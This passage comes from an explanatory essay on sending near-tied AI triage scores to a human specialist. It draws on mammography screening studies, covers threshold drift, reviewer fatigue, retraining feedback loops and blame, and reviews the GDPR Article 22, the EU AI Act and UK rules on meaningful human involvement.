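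*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as PRAIM, studied a more cautious version. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software scored each examination from 0 to 1 and had two thresholds. The developers had used past data to set the lower threshold so that about 60% of examinations scored below it, and the upper one so that about 1.5% scored above it. The software tagged examinations below the lower threshold "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination above the upper threshold normal, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again. The software neither tagged nor flagged the remaining 38% or so.

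Radiologists still read every examination and chose case by case whether to use the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The adjustments matter because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, which left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. The result held up under several checks, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

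The study also gives some idea of what a wider band would achieve. Among the 262,055 examinations with a "normal" tag, radiologists found 45 cancers, or about one in every 5,800 examinations, compared with about one in every 160 overall. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the "normal" examinations unread would have given radiologists 56.7% fewer to read. The AI group would still have had a cancer detection rate 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, and a recall rate 15% lower. But this calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found at the time. Cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed would appear later, and the researchers planned two to three years of follow-up to look for them.

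In September 2026 Vara, the company behind the software, received European certification for a version that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. All other examinations still go to at least one radiologist. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that PRAIM tested a different arrangement. Vara wrote that screening programmes would not adopt the new arrangement immediately.

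### Rules in use and rules on paper

Thresholds in breast screening mostly come from practical targets or the software's makers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies. Three used the manufacturer's default threshold, four used one set in advance on outside data, and one used a threshold from the developers' own validation data. Two set the threshold to meet a target, such as excluding about half of all examinations. One set it after the test results were known, and two used no threshold. The review lists none that calculated a threshold from the costs of errors and reviews.

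In pooled results, systems that used AI to sort examinations required 44–70% fewer initial readings and led to 11% fewer recalls, while finding about the same number of cancers. However, most of the studies simulated the new workflow on past examinations.

Double thresholds set by target shares are in real use, though people still read every examination in PRAIM. Software has been certified to clear normal mammograms without a human reader, but this has little or no routine use yet. Employers have used bands based on standard errors, as San Francisco did for police promotions. Muric and Minton, Chan and colleagues, and Qiang and colleagues tested their methods on stored or simulated data, and none reports a trial in which the method decided real cases. Chow's rule is over half a century old and underlies much of this research, but a clinic that used it to set its band would still need its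 own trial.

### Testing and resetting the band

Before relying on a band, the clinic could run the algorithm for several months without acting on its scores. Specialists would triage every letter as usual, and the clinic would compare their choices with what happened to patients whose scores fell at each distance from the cut-off. It should choose the width from one set of letters and test it on later ones, because a width that closely fits past cases will usually perform worse on new ones.

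Once the band is in use, the specialist should also read a few letters chosen at random from outside it. If 2% of clear cases contained a gross error that the specialist would recognise, reading 150 such letters would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At three letters a week, that would take about a year.

Thresholds can go out of date even when the algorithm still ranks people well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography software at 12 London sites in 2023. The software did not affect anyone's care, and its threshold was based on data from 2016. At one screening service, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the threshold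 after about two weeks, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second.

The software separated cancers from normal breasts about as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both periods, but the threshold no longer suited the scores. If all the clinic's scores rose by 5 points, a band fixed at 68 to 73 would hold patients who used to score 63 to 68. A band that followed the 20th place would move with the scores, but a clinic with a fixed cut-off would have to recalibrate them. Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied a lot from week to week, which makes a real shift hard to spot quickly.

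### Groups with larger errors

With a band of fixed width, the chance that a patient's true score lies on the other side of the cut-off can differ between patients with the same score. Suppose a clinic sends the specialist everyone who scores within 3 points of a fixed cut-off. For a typical patient at the edge of the band, whose score has a standard error of 3 points, that chance is about 16%. For a patient at the edge with a rare disease and a standard error of 8 points, it is about 35%.

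The clinic could hand over any patient with at least a 25% chance of being on the wrong side of the cut-off. The band would then extend 2 points either side for typical patients and 5.4 points for those with the rare disease. This equalises the risk of a wrong order, but it also exposes the second group more to the specialist's delays and biases. The wider band is worth using only if the specialist can help these patients, and a specialist who knows little about the disease may not be able to.

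Widening the band is the wrong remedy when a group's scores are consistently too high or too low. Kelly and colleagues found that the software recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner, compared with 6.3% for an older model by the same manufacturer. If the women were otherwise similar, it would make sense to adjust the scores or the threshold for the newer scanner. Sending more of its borderline images to a radiologist would leave the shift in place for women whose scores fall outside the band.

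### Nudging a case into the band

Once people know where the band is, they have a reason to move cases into it. In the clinic, one extra point moves a patient from 67 into the group that shares the last four appointments. A family doctor who notices that the phrase "severe pain" adds a point or two may start using it more freely, out of concern for the patient. Some doctors will aim higher, because a patient who scores 74 gets an appointment without review. There are only 20 appointments, so each patient who gains one this way displaces a patient whose doctor wrote a plainer letter.

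The clinic can look for this in its records. With about 1.3 letters per point each week, it should see roughly 70 letters a year at each score near the cut-off. If it saw 100 at 68 and only 40 at 67, it would have good reason to check the letters at 68 against later test results.

The software could also make the edge of the band less abrupt by sending the specialist a fifth of the letters that score 64, two-fifths of those that score 65, and so on up to all of them at 68, instead of every letter at 68 and none at 67. An extra point would then raise a patient's chance of a human reading by at most 20 percentage points, and the specialist would regularly see letters from outside the original band.

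## How the rule divides work and responsibility

Under the clinic's near-tie rule, the specialist reads eight letters a week and the software decides the other 92. The specialist's workload falls by less than 92%, because near ties take longer to read than clear letters. If a clear letter takes three minutes and a near tie takes 12, reading all 100 letters would take a little over six hours and reading only the eight near ties would take 96 minutes, a saving of about three-quarters. At 12 minutes a letter, the clinic needs 40 hours of reading to get one more appointment to a patient who needs it, compared with about 17 hours at five minutes a letter.

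### Working without easy cases

The specialist rarely finds out which of these decisions were right. Patients who get an urgent appointment come in soon, but those who don't may wait months and then see a different doctor. A single result is also weak evidence of the specialist's judgment. If a patient who scored 68 misses out and later proves to have needed the appointment, that was already the most likely outcome. Testing whether the specialist does better than guessing could take more than 450 pairs of patients, which is more than two years of decisions at eight letters, or four pairs, a week.

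Doctors learn more quickly from easy cases than from near ties. A junior doctor who reads an obvious letter about inflamed arteries, and hears a few days later that a test confirmed the diagnosis, has learned what such a letter looks like. A doctor who reads only near ties doesn't get that practice, and will be less useful if the software fails and someone has to triage all 100 letters.

Some people may prefer the harder work. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases that a model had passed to them than on cases chosen at random. But it also cites the argument that a model gives no help with the cases it hands over, so the expert faces the hardest ones alone.

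### Time limits on close calls

Psychologists often model a choice as a process of gathering noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Let *v* be the rate at which evidence builds up for the better option and *a* the amount a person needs before deciding. In the simplest version, with the noise set to 1,

chance of choosing correctly = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*av*))

average time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*),

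where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Set *a* to 1. When the options are far apart (*v* = 2), the person chooses correctly 98% of the time and takes about 0.5 units of time. When they are close (*v* = 0.1), the person takes 1 unit and is right only 55% of the time. The close call takes twice as long and comes out little better than a coin toss.

People could avoid this by settling for less evidence when a choice looks close, but they tend not to. In *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, Oud, Krajbich and colleagues (2016) gave participants limited time to spread over many choices. Participants spent too much of it choosing between options of nearly equal value, where a mistake mattered little. They used their time better and got better results overall when the researchers cut them off for taking too long.

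The finding supports a time limit for the specialist, but the clinic could apply it only to rereading and allow time for finding new facts. People in these experiments had nothing to look up, so they could use extra time only to deliberate. A specialist can phone the family doctor about a missing blood test, and a call like that may be the main reason to involve a person at all. If the specialist were still undecided after, say, 12 minutes, the clinic could follow the score or draw lots.

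### A lopsided mix of cases

A handoff band also changes the mix of patients a reviewer sees. If the scores are calibrated, the share of reviewed patients who need the service will be close to the cut-off. In the clinic's band, about 70% of patients need an urgent appointment. In a service that sends people to hospital when their chance of an emergency is above 9%, only about one in 11 reviewed patients would have an emergency.

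Systems that learn to defer can produce lopsided caseloads too. Pesenti and colleagues tested three of them on chest X-rays, where only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems could defer 10% of the images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The systems had been trained on few examples of the condition, and their predictions about it were less certain.

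The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each. In the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one type. People did worse on whichever type was common. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the others, although the overall effect of group was not significant in the researchers' statistical model.

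People probably expected a more even mix, so after a long run of "smooth" they began to doubt themselves and wrongly switched to "non-smooth". Students do something similar in multiple-choice exams after several "B" answers in a row. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the participants were members of the public who got no feedback.

In earlier research on airport security and breast screening, people missed a larger share of targets when targets made up 10% or less of the images, which is nearly the opposite problem. This would be the more dangerous error for a service with a 9% cut-off, because the reviewer would be overlooking emergencies. The clinic's specialist is partly protected from both effects, because under the rule they choose the best four of eight patients instead of judging each one separately. Any clinic can also tell reviewers that the mix may be uneven, as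 Pesenti and colleagues suggest.

### Reviewers who tire

Most systems that learn to defer treat the expert as equally good all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, they would wrongly flag about 17 of every 100 healthy women in the early morning and 28 in the late morning.

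Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to such changes. It tracks how far through a session the expert is and whether the expert's recent answers were right, and it sends the expert fewer cases when their accuracy drops. On chest X-rays, its average area under the curve was about 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a system that ignored time. The gain would probably be smaller in a hospital, because the radiologist was simulated and the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare.

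They also replayed real answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In the simulated version of that test, most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback on whether the expert's answers were right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A clinic could therefore get some of the benefit without new software by finding out when its specialist is most accurate and scheduling near-tied cases for those times.

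Reading eight letters is unlikely to exhaust anyone. Fatigue would matter more if a health service sent the near-tied cases from 30 clinics to one full-time reviewer, who would then read nothing else.

An adjusting system also has drawbacks. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers. They also warn that people oversee less when the machine takes more cases, which is harmful if the machine is making the mistakes. In the clinic, the width of the band would also depend on the time of day, so a patient who scored 68 might get a human reading at nine o'clock but not at noon.

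### Showing or hiding the scores

A specialist who sees that one patient scored 71 and the other 70 may start out favoring the first. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which showing people the model's prediction pulled their answers towards it and affected their performance. Hiding the scores avoids this pull but also withholds evidence. Within the clinic's band, the gap can be as wide as 5 points, and when it is, the scores rank the two patients correctly 88% of the time.

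The earlier formula for the value of review, again with a typical shift (*s*) of 4 points, gives the gain when the specialist sees the scores and weighs them properly. If the scores are hidden, the specialist reverses the order whenever the letters favour the lower-scoring patient, which happens half the time, so the average gain is *s* × 0.399 − *d*/2, where *d* is the gap between the scores.

| Gap (points) | Gain with scores shown and properly weighed | Gain with scores hidden |
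|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.90 |

Hiding the scores does almost no harm for the closest pairs. When the gap is 5 points, the clinic would do better without the specialist. The figures in the middle column are optimistic, though, because they are based on the assumption that people correctly weigh a score they have seen. Someone who always defers to the score gains nothing, whatever the gap.

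The clinic could get most of both benefits by having the specialist rank the eight letters and recording that ranking before showing the scores. The clinic would then also have a record of what the specialist adds without being influenced by the scores. The specialist would still know that every letter in the pile is a near tie. Mixing in a few clear cases would prevent this, and the clinic needs to do that anyway to check for gross errors.

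### Retraining on the results

Software suppliers retrain their models on recent cases, and once the near-tie rule is running, it affects the outcomes of those cases. Suppose the supplier trains the next version to predict who got an urgent appointment. Everyone who scored above 73 got one and nobody below 68 did. In the band, four patients in eight got one each week. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give a score of about 100 to patients who used to score above the band, 50 to those inside it and 0 to those below it.

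The new scores would look far more confident than the old ones, but the new model would have learned nothing more about illness. It would have copied the old model's decisions on 92 letters and the specialist's on eight. Few scores would fall in a band fixed at 68 to 73, so the clinic might conclude that it no longer needed a reviewer. If the specialist had been marking women down, the new model could learn to do the same to patients whose letters no one reads.

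Training on what later happened to patients is safer, but decisions affect those outcomes too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that rated patients with pneumonia as lower risk if they also had asthma. The hospital had been sending such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept more of them alive. In the clinic, patients whom the specialist moves up will get earlier treatment and may avoid lasting damage. If the supplier uses lasting damage to identify urgent cases, the patients who avoided it will look as though they could have waited.

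The clinic can limit the problem by recording need separately from the decision, for example by having the doctor who sees each patient judge how soon the appointment should have been. It should also mark which cases a person decided. Drawing lots for some of the near ties would also help, because only chance would then determine which of these similar patients were seen early, and the clinic could compare them fairly with those who were not.

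### Who decides how much people decide

According to Pesenti and colleagues, the user sets the share of cases that a system keeps. In the clinic, lowering that share moves appointments from the software to the specialist. The comparison below applies the possible bands to the week's scores from the last section.

| Scores in the band | Letters the specialist reads | Appointments the specialist gives out (of 20) |
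|---|---|---|
| 69–72 | 4 | 2 |
| 68–73 | 8 | 4 |
| 67–74 | 12 | 6 |
| 63–78 | 23 | 10 |
| 37–89 | 68 | 18 |

With any of these bands, the clinic could truthfully tell patients that a specialist makes the close calls, but the specialist would control a tenth of the appointments under the narrowest band and nine-tenths under the widest. A manager could switch between the two in an afternoon, or a supplier could do so through a default setting that nobody at the clinic examined.

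The width of the band is therefore a technical setting that also determines who has authority. A clinic that takes human judgement seriously should name the person who can change the band and have that person explain any change. It should also publish how many appointments the specialist decides and how often the specialist departs from the software's order. The number of letters read is less informative, because a specialist could read 68 letters and confirm the software's order on all of them.

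### Blame for close calls

Each week, the clinic's band holds eight patients, each with about a 70% chance of needing an urgent appointment, but only four appointments are available. A specialist who chose at random would turn away about 2.8 patients a week who needed one. A specialist who never made a mistake would still turn away about 1.7 a week, or close to 90 a year, because in most weeks more than four of the eight need one.

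Each of those decisions has the specialist's name on it. The 76 patients below the band include many more who needed an urgent appointment, but nobody read their letters, so a family looking for the person responsible may find only a supplier, a manager and a setting. Elish (2019) called a position like the specialist's a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the outcome absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

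A specialist who expects blame will probably lean towards following the score, because "the software ranked her lower" is easier to explain than a judgement that went wrong. The clinic would then be paying a specialist to repeat a ranking based on a one-point difference. Clinics can reduce this pressure by judging reviewers on their record over many cases, and by judging any single decision on whether it was reasonable given the letter.

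Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace such problems to a habit of adding a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that combined systems have problems of their own in practice and need their own rules, although the lists suggest that such systems will have the strengths of both. They want policymakers to choose the person's role and then design the whole system around it, and they take no side on whether people or machines should decide.

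The table applies six of their roles to the clinic.

| Role | What the specialist would do | What the near-tie rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch mistakes by the software | Only mistakes near the cut-off |
| Resilience | Take over if the software fails | Little practice with ordinary letters |
| Justificatory | Give patients reasons | Reasons for eight patients a week |
| Dignitary | Make sure a person considers each patient as an individual | Eight patients a week |
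| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Blame for close calls, with no control over the rest |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A pause at near ties but not at clear cases |

Their list also includes people who are there to show that humans took part, people kept on to preserve jobs ("warm bodies") and people who help others use the system. The near-tie rule suits a narrow corrective role. It does little for dignity. If patients deserve to have a person consider their case, a patient who scored 45 deserves it as much as one who scored 70. A clinic that wants someone to be responsible for the whole triage process should choose whoever selected the software and the band.

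Human decision-makers may also struggle to justify their decisions honestly. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that a judge who knows the facts but is unsure what they ought to do, and who responds rationally to that uncertainty, will generally not give an explanation that matches how they reached the decision. A specialist torn between Maria and Tom could have the same trouble, and might write to the losing patient as if every reason had favored the other. The demand for honest explanations is therefore a weaker argument for human decision-makers than it seems. But Cox is just as doubtful of the claim that people are owed only the *better* decision, whoever makes it. The person who builds an idea of "better" into the machine may be as unsure as the judge.

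### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, which need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

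The EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a woman's credit score to a lender, which then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

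For the eight patients in the band, the clinic is in a fairly strong position under this test, because a specialist reads their letters and can reverse the order, and the score alone has little influence on who is chosen. That position would weaken if the clinic's records showed that the specialist nearly always followed the score. Asking the specialist to rank the patients before seeing the scores would help prove that the review was real.

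Near-tie review does not help the other 92 patients. Most of them can safely wait, so it is debatable whether being put on the ordinary list affects them significantly. But European data protection authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect, and the effect on a patient who is losing their sight would be very serious. After the SCHUFA judgment, the clinic could not avoid Article 22 by having a clerk book appointments in the order of the scores. It would need explicit consent or a suitable law for its clear cases. Article 22 also entitles people to human intervention in many of the decisions it permits, so a patient who scored 45 may need a way to reach a person.

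### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department. A system that schedules medical appointments is not high-risk under the same heading because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies.

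The clinic's software is somewhere between the two, because it allocates appointments by judging how ill people are. It could be high-risk by another route if it counts as a medical device. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the high-risk rules cover devices of roughly Class IIa and above, which an independent body must approve. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually Class IIa or higher.

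Under the Commission's draft, a supplier can't take the software out of the high-risk group "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because a human reviewer doesn't change what the software is for. One of the draft's high-risk examples is software that flags life-threatening calls in an emergency queue, even though a human call-taker makes the decision. Splitting the software wouldn't take it out of the group either. If one program scored the letters and another chose which to send to the specialist, the Commission would treat them as a single system.

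Under Article 14 of the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is working badly, avoid relying on it too much, override its output "in any particular situation", and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to read every case, and it allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk. A clinic could therefore let software decide most of its letters and still comply.

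Near-tie review alone would still not be enough, because a specialist who sees only scores from 68 to 73 can't override a score of 45 or notice that a whole group of patients is scoring too low. The clinic would need to give someone access to all the scores, the power to change any of them, and regular samples of cases from outside the band.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must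 comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards had been published.

### The UK's rules on meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

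A clinic benefits less from the change than most organisations do. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that tougher rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. For a significant decision that relies on such data, the clinic generally needs either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. These requirements are close to those in the EU's Article 22.

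The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which includes scoring people on their health. Keystone Law advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The clinic's specialist meets both conditions for the eight letters in the band, but no one meets either for the other 92. An appeals process would give those patients one of the safeguards the law requires, but it would not count as involvement in the decision because it would happen afterwards.

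Regulators expect this to be a common problem. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK rules, published draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations are inconsistent in putting meaningful human involvement into practice.

A clinic without consent or legal authority to automate its clear cases would have to involve a person in each of them. Reading the other 92 letters at three minutes each would take more than four and a half hours a week, which is all the time the near-tie rule had saved.
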